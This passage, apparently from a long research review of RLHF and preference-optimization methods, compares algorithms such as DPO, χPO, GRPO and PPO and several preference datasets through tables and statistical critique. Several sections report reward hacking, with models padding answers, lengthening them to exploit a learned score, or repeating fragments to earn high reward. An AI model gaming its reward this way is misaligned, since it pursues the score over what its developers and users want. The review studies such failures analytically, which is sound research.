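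On summaries, REINFORCE padded its answers even though it stayed closer to the reference model than P3O and PRPO did. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking, and a large one isn't necessarily harmful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) came to a similar conclusion. With a pessimistic reward model and no KL penalty, PPO found good policies that a penalty would have excluded because they were far from the reference model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N and proves that it helps, though in a setting the paper describes as a simplified abstraction.

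POWER-DL, from December 2024, addresses two errors caused by sparse data. A bad answer can look good, or a good answer can look bad, in which case training can leave the model worse than it started. To address the first error, the method maximizes a worst-case reward. To address the second, it gradually adjusts the labels of unreliable comparisons until those comparisons stop influencing training. The reported gains over DPO are up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. A language model judges the answers in both benchmarks, so scores would also rise if the model learned a bias that the judge shares with the training labels.

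### A stronger penalty than KL

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that overoptimization happens because algorithms use the information in the comparisons badly, rather than because the comparisons contain too little information. If so, that would be a good reason to work on optimizers.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a million replies and training raises this to once in ten. The KL divergence is only about 1.1. Huang and colleagues propose penalizing the χ² divergence instead:

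$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1\right)$$

In this case the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 5,000. The large value reflects a risk, because a reward model trained on the reference model's answers will rarely have seen this answer. Suppose it overrates this answer by 10 and scores all others perfectly. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is 0.01, but it overestimates the trained model's average reward by 1. In general, the average error on the trained model's answers is at most the root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers multiplied by $\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}}$, which is about 100 here. No such bound holds for the KL divergence.

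χPO changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, χPO uses $z + \log z$ and clips extreme differences. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact KL solution can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000, while the limit for χPO is on the order of 11.

Huang and colleagues proved that χPO comes close to the best policy that the comparisons cover well, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. They also constructed a case in which DPO's error shrinks only as $1/\log n$, even with the best choice of $\beta$. Starting from a thousand comparisons, halving the error at these rates would take four thousand with χPO and a million with DPO. Earlier papers, including *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), had made DPO pessimistic by adding a term that keeps the reference model's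 answers likely. Huang and colleagues showed that this term gives the same guarantee only under a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy.

They tested χPO on Reddit summaries:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
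| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, where the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it still works when the developer chooses a bad setting, which is useful because developers may not notice that they have trained too long. But a developer who has already tuned DPO well would gain little from switching to χPO.

### Worst-case reward or worst-case regret

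An optimizer can also be too cautious. Distributionally robust optimization maximizes the worst-case reward over all reward functions within some distance of the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that this is too pessimistic. It proposes minimizing worst-case regret instead, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward function.

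Suppose answers A, B and C have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the scores may be wrong by 2 in total.

| Training rule | Probability of A | Probability of B | Lowest possible reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the proxy | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maximize worst-case reward | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Minimize worst-case regret | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The second rule divides the probability equally between A and B because it only guards against a fall in the score of the most likely answer. The third gives A more probability because A's score is higher. If the proxy is exactly right, the three rules yield rewards of 3, 2.5 and 2.75, so both cautious rules yield less than the first. If A is really worth 2 and B 3, they yield 2, 2.5 and 2.25. Wang and colleagues proved that when the proxy ranks the answers correctly, minimizing regret never gives a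 lower true reward than maximizing the worst case, even if the proxy's scores are inaccurate.

The rule becomes a bonus added to the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. The assumed size of the reward's errors grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the gold reward with this bonus peaked at 1.43 above its starting value, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO, 1.00 for an ensemble with a variance penalty and 0.79 for worst-case reward.

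The ensemble's peak was below plain PPO's, although ensembles did well in the 2023 experiments. The earlier study compared gold scores at the end of training, where resisting a late decline helps, while Wang and colleagues compared each method's peak.

Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to set the initial allowance for errors and to tune the other settings. The benefit of caution depends partly on knowing how wrong the reward is, as it does with Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule.

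### Whether caution can backfire

Developers often use DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards, and one might expect a cautious first stage to make the second safer. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its reference. They then trained each version on school-level maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and tracked how many answers were correct. Their measure of reward hacking rose with $\beta$:

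| $\beta$ in the DPO stage | Cumulative hacking measure | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

This is weak evidence. Three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with $\beta$, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a cautious first stage.

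The hacking measure is also hard to interpret. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. But the difference was negative for most of training, the reverse of what reward hacking should produce, and for the lowest $\beta$ it reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would produce numbers of that size, because the formula would then divide the accuracy by only a tiny constant.

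Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is that high $\beta$ makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves it more prone to exploiting the reward models. But entropy, which measures variety of word choice, was nearly the same for all three models after DPO. In their appendix, they also derive that entropy rises with $\beta$, which contradicts the proposition they set out to prove. No one appears to have published a reply or replication. The possibility deserves a better test because a cautious first stage does not correct the reward used in the second.

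### Biases that run through all the labels

More data makes pessimistic methods less cautious, which is appropriate when the only problem is a shortage of data. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time. The fitted reward is then 0.85 higher for the wrong answer. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 0.42 with 100 comparisons and about 0.80 with 10,000. Even the pessimistic estimate therefore favours the wrong answer, and more strongly with more comparisons. The guarantees for P3O and χPO don't cover this case, because they are proved on the assumption that the preferences behind the data are the true ones.

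A fixed penalty or a large allowance for errors can still limit the harm, because it restrains the model whatever the source of the error. But it also restrains real improvements, since nothing in the data distinguishes them from the effects of the bias. Research on cautious optimizers therefore mainly narrows the estimation gap, and is most valuable when the reward's errors come from sparse or noisy data. It can reduce the damage from a specification gap, but it doesn't show what people want.

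An optimizer can, however, stop a flawed reward from overriding a reliable one. *G3PO* (2026) combines a check of the final answer with a learned score for the reasoning. It uses the learned score only to rank answers with the same result on the check, so a wrong answer can never rank above a correct one. In training runs on maths problems that lasted three times the usual period, accuracy fell by 1.6 points with GRPO, which used the sum of the two rewards, and by 0.5 with G3PO. Under G3PO, the learned score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers became 1.9 times as long, so the model was still exploiting the learned score. Both methods had the same check, and G3PO lost less accuracy because it gave the check priority.

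Caution does not help when the reward undervalues something good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes a test in a small grid world where the proxy penalized visits to some squares that were worth visiting. Without new preference comparisons, a cautious optimizer would have had no reason to visit those squares. Adding comparisons corrected the proxy, and the policy became nearly optimal, although this took more comparisons than when the proxy only overrated things.

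## Controlled comparisons of training algorithms

AuxDPO, P3O and χPO each came with experiments in which the new method did well. These results are hard to compare, because each paper uses its own base model, data and benchmarks, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. A controlled comparison fixes the base model and training data and changes only the algorithm, so the remaining differences in score show how much a developer could gain by switching optimizers.

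### Eight losses with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight direct alignment algorithms in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They first trained each base model to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied every algorithm to the same fixed set of preference comparisons. For each algorithm, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, and reported the best result.

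The algorithms differ mainly in how they treat a pair of answers. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, such as the log-ratios in DPO. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A pointwise loss pushes $s_w$ up and $s_l$ down separately. Typical examples are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_w - s_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(\beta s_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta s_l).$$

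With $\beta = 1$, the pairwise loss is 0.13 both for a pair whose chosen and rejected answers score 3 and 1 and for a pair whose answers score 1 and −1. The pointwise losses are 1.36 and 0.63. A pointwise algorithm therefore adjusts the model more strongly on the first pair, mainly to lower the rejected answer's score, even though the model already ranks both pairs correctly by the same margin.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise algorithms. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, and ORPO uses the odds of producing an answer. The pointwise algorithms are APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT.

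| Model and test | Pairwise losses | Pointwise losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, wins against reference summaries | 90.2–91.6% | 87.2–92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | about 28% | about 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0–21.5% | 13.5–17.3% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, so they correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. On summaries, seven of the eight algorithms were within 2.4 points of one another, a spread hardly larger than chance would produce with 500 test summaries. The 3B model also scored about 10 or 11% on AlpacaEval with both pairwise and pointwise losses. A difference between the two kinds of loss appeared at 8B, and again with Mistral 7B, where every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one.

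There are 70 ways to divide eight algorithms into two groups of four, and at 8B the pairwise–pointwise division gave the largest difference of all 70. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can produce. This result is good evidence that the grouping matters, but it doesn't help in choosing among the four pairwise losses.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use up some of the model's capacity by shifting scores that are already in the right order. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it can't learn the difficult pairs with either loss. The choice of loss would then matter only on tasks of moderate difficulty. This is a hypothesis, although smaller experiments in the paper support it.

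### How much one setting can change

ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$ and combined imitation with preference learning in a single stage. When Gorbatovski and colleagues put a separate SFT stage first, ORPO's score on AlpacaEval rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4% in that test. They then added a $\beta$ and tuned it:

| Gain from tuning $\beta$ | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
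| 3B model, summaries | 7.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 8B model, AlpacaEval 2 | 3.5 points | 8.3 points |

At 8B parameters, tuning $\beta$ improved ASFT by more than the five points that separate pairwise from pointwise losses. On summaries, comparing ASFT at $\beta = 1$ with a well-tuned DPO would have shown a gap of about 47 points, but the gap was 4 when both were tuned. Some published advantages of new losses may therefore have come from unequal tuning. In DPO, tuning $\beta$ also changes the objective.

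There is also a mathematical reason to expect similar results from many variants. In *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a general distribution $\zeta$, and recovered several known losses by choosing different forms of $\zeta$. DPO uses the reference model itself. R-DPO divides the reference model's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with length, which discourages long answers. On this view, many new algorithms make small changes to the distribution the model has to stay close to. SimPO fits less exactly, because its $\zeta$ depends on the model being trained, while the derivation treats $\zeta$ as fixed. SimPO's scores in the next experiment also show that a shared formula doesn't guarantee similar results.

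### Twenty variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) makes the strongest case against further work on loss functions. Li did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, with eight algorithms at sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though not every algorithm at every size. A separate experiment compared DPO and 19 of its variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. Li trained nearly all the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and measured how many new problems they solved.

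No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. From all the runs together Li derived a ranking of how much each design choice matters:

| Design choice | Li's estimate | Other results in the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | about 50 points | The 0.5B and 7B models already differed by 56 points before this training |
| Training paradigm, such as imitation or preference training | about 10 points | SFT was the best offline method at 1.5B and the worst at 7B |
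| Online or offline training | about 9 points | The best online method beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5B but SFT by only 3.6, and lost to both at 0.5B |
| Loss function | about 1 point | At 7B, four preference losses ranged over 5.6 points |

The first row compares different starting models, so it measures what pretraining and earlier tuning had already achieved. It doesn't help a developer with a given model decide where to put effort. The third row depends on one successful online algorithm, SGRPO, which reached 58.0% at 1.5B. Two others, GSPO and CISPO, reached only 39.6% and 5.2% at the same size.

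The last row matters most for research priorities, but the data don't support it well. ORPO averaged 53.9% over its five seeds and DPO 49.8%, a gain of 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013. Because there were 19 comparisons with DPO, Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, and ORPO's result missed it. The correction is reasonable, because 19 independent tests would have a 62% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if every variant were exactly as good as DPO. But ORPO's gain may still be real, and its ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points.

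Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. But DPO's accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation and the corrected threshold, a standard power calculation gives a detectable difference of roughly 8 points, so the experiment could easily have missed gains of 3 or 4 points. To show that two losses are equivalent, a researcher would have to choose a margin, say 1 point, and find a confidence interval for their difference that lies entirely within it. ORPO's interval lies entirely above 1 point, although its result is the highest of 19 and therefore probably an overestimate.

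Half of the 19 variants scored at least 2.4 points above or below DPO. Some of these differences are noise, but noise is less likely to explain Li's main comparison at the same size, where all three IPO runs scored at least 2.4 points above the best of three DPO runs.

Two problems make the results harder to interpret. A software bug put the training data in the same order for every seed, and for 12 of the 20 variants all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Their reported accuracies still differ, so it is unclear what the variation between seeds measures. Li also used default settings instead of tuning each variant. For SimPO these were $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin of 0.5, which a pair reaches only when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected answer's, making its typical token about 150 times as probable. SimPO was among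 the best algorithms in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned comparison, so its poor result at 1.5B may be due more to the settings than to the loss.

### When the order reverses

With the same settings, SimPO went from last place to first at 7B:

| Algorithm | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
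| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. At 7B, the algorithms' scores spanned 9.4 points, and their ranking was almost the reverse of the ranking at 1.5B. Only IPO and KTO kept their relative positions. A loss function that changed scores by 1 point could not produce this pattern.

Part of the reversal comes from formatting. The standard score counts an answer only if it follows the required format, while the lenient score uses a more flexible search for the final number. Under lenient scoring, the spread halves to 4.7 points and SimPO falls from first place to fourth. Li recognized that SimPO's success depended on well-formatted answers. The best algorithm at 7B therefore depends on whether the user's objective includes correct formatting.

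The 7B results also lack a usable estimate of noise, because Li fixed the bug only for reruns at smaller sizes. At 3B, two DPO runs after the fix differed by 4 points, so small differences in the 7B column could easily be due to chance.

The choice of algorithm affected how well the models learned GSM8K, the training task, but had almost no effect on anything else Li measured. Scores for five 1.5B models spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and 0.47 points on three tests of general reasoning.

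### A wider field of algorithms

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 runs, including older reinforcement learning methods that few people use on language models. Each algorithm had the same tuning budget, three values for each of three settings. The models were Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, and the tasks were Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. A larger reward model then judged how often each trained model beat its own starting point:

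| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online version | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

Deep Q-networks, a method best known for playing video games, left the model worse than it started. The choice of algorithm clearly matters when the options vary this widely, but it is harder to tell whether it matters among the top performers. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so two algorithms have to differ by roughly 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries could therefore be due to chance.

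The judge adds uncertainty, since Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at about 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only about 70% of the time. Spangher and colleagues also found that some models earned high rewards by collapsing into repetitive text. In one of their examples of bad behaviour, a model asked to summarize a post about a relationship wrote "increa" over and over.

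PPO's mediocre result conflicts with an earlier study. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, but only after they had improved its implementation. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model to solve programming problems, with a reward for passing all the tests, and counted a problem as solved if one of five attempts worked:

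| Training | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| PPO, also with normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| PPO, also with larger batches | 42.3% |
| PPO, also with a slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |

An advantage is how much better an answer scored than expected, and normalizing puts these values on a common scale. Together, the three changes added 26 points, much more than the gap between PPO and iterative DPO. A researcher who had stopped at the first version would have concluded that PPO does more harm than good. Different papers may use the name "PPO" for quite different optimizers. Spangher and colleagues tuned PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature but not its batch size, which could explain some of the disagreement.

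### Fixed datasets or fresh answers

The largest consistent difference in this literature is between offline training, which uses a fixed set of answers, and online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers that a reward model or a test scores. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that offline training is limited to the comparisons in its dataset, so it may miss mistakes that appear only in the model's own answers.

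In 2024, Xu and colleagues reported the most extreme result. On competitive programming problems from CodeContests, SFT alone solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code, which is possible because DPO's loss hardly constrains text outside its dataset. A score of zero means that training broke down, so it is a poor guide to how far DPO usually falls behind PPO. The training data also differed, since DPO learned from programs in the dataset and PPO from tests of its own attempts.

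On dialogue, the difference was much smaller. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. Iterative DPO, which periodically collects new answers, narrowed the gap to 36% against 28%.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of training on new answers by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled a set of comparisons and judged the results. The offline version learned directly from these comparisons, while the online version learned from its own new answers, labelled by a proxy model trained on the same comparisons. Both versions therefore had the same information about the gold preferences.

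Online training reached a higher peak than offline training on all four datasets and generally scored better at the same KL divergence. The design favoured offline training, because the researchers tried many settings for it but only one for online training. Both versions eventually overoptimized, so the better optimizer raised the peak but did not prevent the later decline.

Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations. One was that online training uses more varied answers. They saved everything the online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it offline. This barely helped, except on one dataset, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Another was that the original answers were too poor. Training offline on the much better answers from the finished online model improved the starting model only slightly. Using answers similar to those the model itself gave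 at the start of training did help. Offline models were better than online ones at telling which of two answers was preferred, but they still wrote worse answers. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the language models got larger.

The result partly depended on the loss. With a simpler loss that imitates only the better answer in each pair, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

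### How fresh the answers need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the DPO loss. They varied how fresh the training answers were by changing how often the copy of the model that generated them received the latest weights. For maths, a program checked the final answer against the correct one. For general requests, a reward model scored the answers. They also trained with GRPO for comparison.

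| Training | Weights updated | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Nearly all the benefit came from updating every 10 steps instead of never. On maths, even updating every 100 steps was enough, scoring 58.9%. This is useful because less frequent updates let a developer generate many answers in parallel. Replacing DPO with GRPO made less difference than using fresh answers, and whether it helped depended on the test. GRPO scored 8 points below online DPO on AlpacaEval, but about 4 points above it on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge.

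These gains needed no further human labels. On general requests, the same reward model scored the offline and online answers, so most of the improvement from 53.2% to 83.1% came from optimizing an unchanged reward better. This improvement is much larger than the differences of a few points between tuned offline losses, and it is the best evidence in these experiments that work on optimizers can still be worthwhile.

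Fresh answers don't always help, though. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, gave three models the same prompts and the same labeller, and trained each either on answers from an existing dataset or on its own. These are the changes in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval:

| Model | Dataset answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +3.1 | +9.5 |
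| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | +0.2 | −1.6 |

The two weaker models did better when trained on the dataset than on their own answers. But after one round on the dataset, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from training on its own answers and 3.0 from training on more of the dataset's answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, and benefits from its own answers once they are good enough to be worth comparing. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) likewise found that online methods beat offline ones on three benchmarks, but were often limited by the quality and variety of the model's own answers.

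Researchers are still trying to get the benefits of online training with only the resources that offline training needs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), for example, trains the language model on a preference model's estimated probabilities instead of only on which response was chosen.

### What a higher score means

Most of these experiments measure success by benchmark accuracy or another AI model's judgment. Either can show that an optimizer raises a score, but not whether the score tracks what people want. For example, when Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B online on general requests alone, its AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4o as judge rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, while its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Reporting only AlpacaEval would have made the optimizer look successful.

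Answers also grew longer during this training because the reward model scored longer answers higher. The researchers therefore chose the version of each model with the best reward after adjusting for length, which corrected the objective by hand for a bias they already knew about.

Correct maths answers and working programs are better measures than a judge's preference, which makes the coding results of Xu and colleagues and the maths results of Lanchantin and colleagues more convincing. But developers use preference training largely for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as tact or a sensible level of detail. The judge of these qualities is often a model trained on preferences much like those in the training data, so it may share their biases.

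## Experiments that change the data and the reward model

A comparison of algorithms on fixed data can't show whether better data would have helped more. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues tested both algorithms and data in one setup, and later studies of preference data build on their work. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning, and changed one component of preference training at a time. They used 11 benchmarks to score each model in six categories, such as coding and safety, and averaged the category scores. Tülu 2 13B scored 56.8 before preference training.

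### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

With DPO as the algorithm, 14 preference datasets led to averages between 51.5 and 61.0. These are seven of them:

| Training comparisons | Who judged the answers | Number of comparisons | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 20,465 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
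| StackExchange | Website users' votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People, one quality at a time | 9,270 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, separate scores averaged | GPT-4, one quality at a time | 60,908 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

Ivison and colleagues then trained with both DPO and PPO on five datasets, after cutting the larger ones to 60,908 comparisons:

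| Training comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant gain. The datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms, and the best scores 6.3 points above the worst under either.

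Comparing 6.3 with 0.7 exaggerates the importance of data, though. The best and worst of five options usually lie further apart than two options do, and a developer would not choose the worst dataset on purpose. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the study, described a more realistic sequence of upgrades in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. Training on HH-RLHF with DPO added 1.3 points, switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and switching to PPO added 1.2 more. Switching datasets therefore added a little over twice as much as switching algorithms. Lambert concluded more broadly that algorithms normally differ less than popular datasets do.

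PPO's advantage also varied by category. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning but 2.5 lower on truthfulness, so a developer who cared mainly about truthfulness would have preferred DPO. PPO training took about three days, compared with nine hours for DPO.

### Why Chatbot Arena data lowered safety

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and vote on the answers. Training on these votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data. This score combines how rarely the model continues hateful text with how well it refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the visitors generally prefer more toxic answers. For instance, someone who asks for an offensive joke may well vote for the model that tells one.

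For a developer who wants a safe model, this is a specification gap, so more votes from the same visitors would not close it. Training on the 2023 votes lowered the safety score to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. The experiment doesn't show whether the drop was smaller with PPO because it learned this preference less completely or for some other reason. That one result accounts for all of PPO's average advantage in safety, because the two algorithms scored within a point of each other on the other four datasets.

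Safety also accounts for much of the difference between datasets. Without the safety category, the range across the 14 datasets shrinks from 9.5 points to 5.5, and the model trained on the 2024 votes scores slightly above the starting model instead of 5 points below it. How much the choice of data matters therefore depends on how much weight the developer gives to safety.

### What the better datasets had in common

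HelpSteer matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many comparisons, and StackExchange did no better with half a million, so the number of comparisons doesn't explain the ranking. Ivison and colleagues point to how the judges scored the answers. In HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the judge rates qualities such as helpfulness separately, and the dataset's users average the ratings. On UltraFeedback, using the average scored 0.7 points higher than using GPT-4's single overall score for the same answers. Averaging reduces noise, but it also changes the objective, because it replaces the judge's own weighting of the qualities with fixed weights.

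GPT-4's labels were not always much better than people's. AlpacaFarm, another dataset, comes in two versions, one labeled by people and one by GPT-4. The model trained on the GPT-4 version scored 56.9 and the one trained on the human version scored 56.2, although the GPT-4 version had twice as many comparisons.

Preference data improved some abilities much more than others. UltraFeedback raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3 and instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8, but no dataset changed factual knowledge by more than a point. Training on preferences between answers apparently teaches a model how to respond more than it teaches new facts.

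### A larger test of datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public datasets using DPO with the same training settings. They trained eight models and averaged each model's scores on 14 benchmarks. The differences between datasets were smaller than in the 2024 study. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averages ranged from 50.2 to 54.0, against 50.1 before preference training. On Qwen 2.5 7B, they ranged from 57.0 to 59.6, against 56.6.

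These averages also hide specialization. A dataset of code comparisons raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55.0 to 45.1.

An independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of the five datasets. Djuhera and colleagues treat the disagreements as a sign of bad labels. Some of the labels probably are bad, but InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another at about the same rate, so in many of these cases the reward model may be wrong or the two answers may be about equally good.

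They then built a mixture from all five datasets, keeping well-written prompts and pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label:

| Training comparisons | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, the best existing dataset | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| First mixture, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With 17,000 more maths and code pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With 3,000 more information and reasoning pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

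The final mixture, called UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models. But filtering alone improved the Llama model by only 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from pairs that the researchers added after the first mixture did poorly on coding and instruction following. They chose these pairs by looking at the same benchmarks they used to report the result, so some of the gain may come from fitting the mixture to those benchmarks. The results on the other six models don't remove this doubt, because they come from the same benchmarks.

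Despite its title, the study used only DPO, so it can't show whether data matters more than the algorithm. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) came closer to varying both. It selected training answers on which several AI evaluators agreed, then trained with KTO, DPO, ORPO and SimPO. KTO used 1,871 single answers, but the other three need pairs of answers to the same prompt, which left 742 pairs from 614 prompts. The paper acknowledges that its results therefore show only that the selected data work with several algorithms, not which algorithm is best.

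### Better answers or better judgements

A preference dataset contains answers as well as judgements about them. If the preferred answers are better than what the model usually writes, the model can improve just by copying them. That improvement doesn't mean the comparisons represent people's preferences more accurately.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B. They collected five answers to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They could then change the preferred answer while keeping the rejected one fixed, or the reverse:

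| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| DPO, low preferred to worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 |
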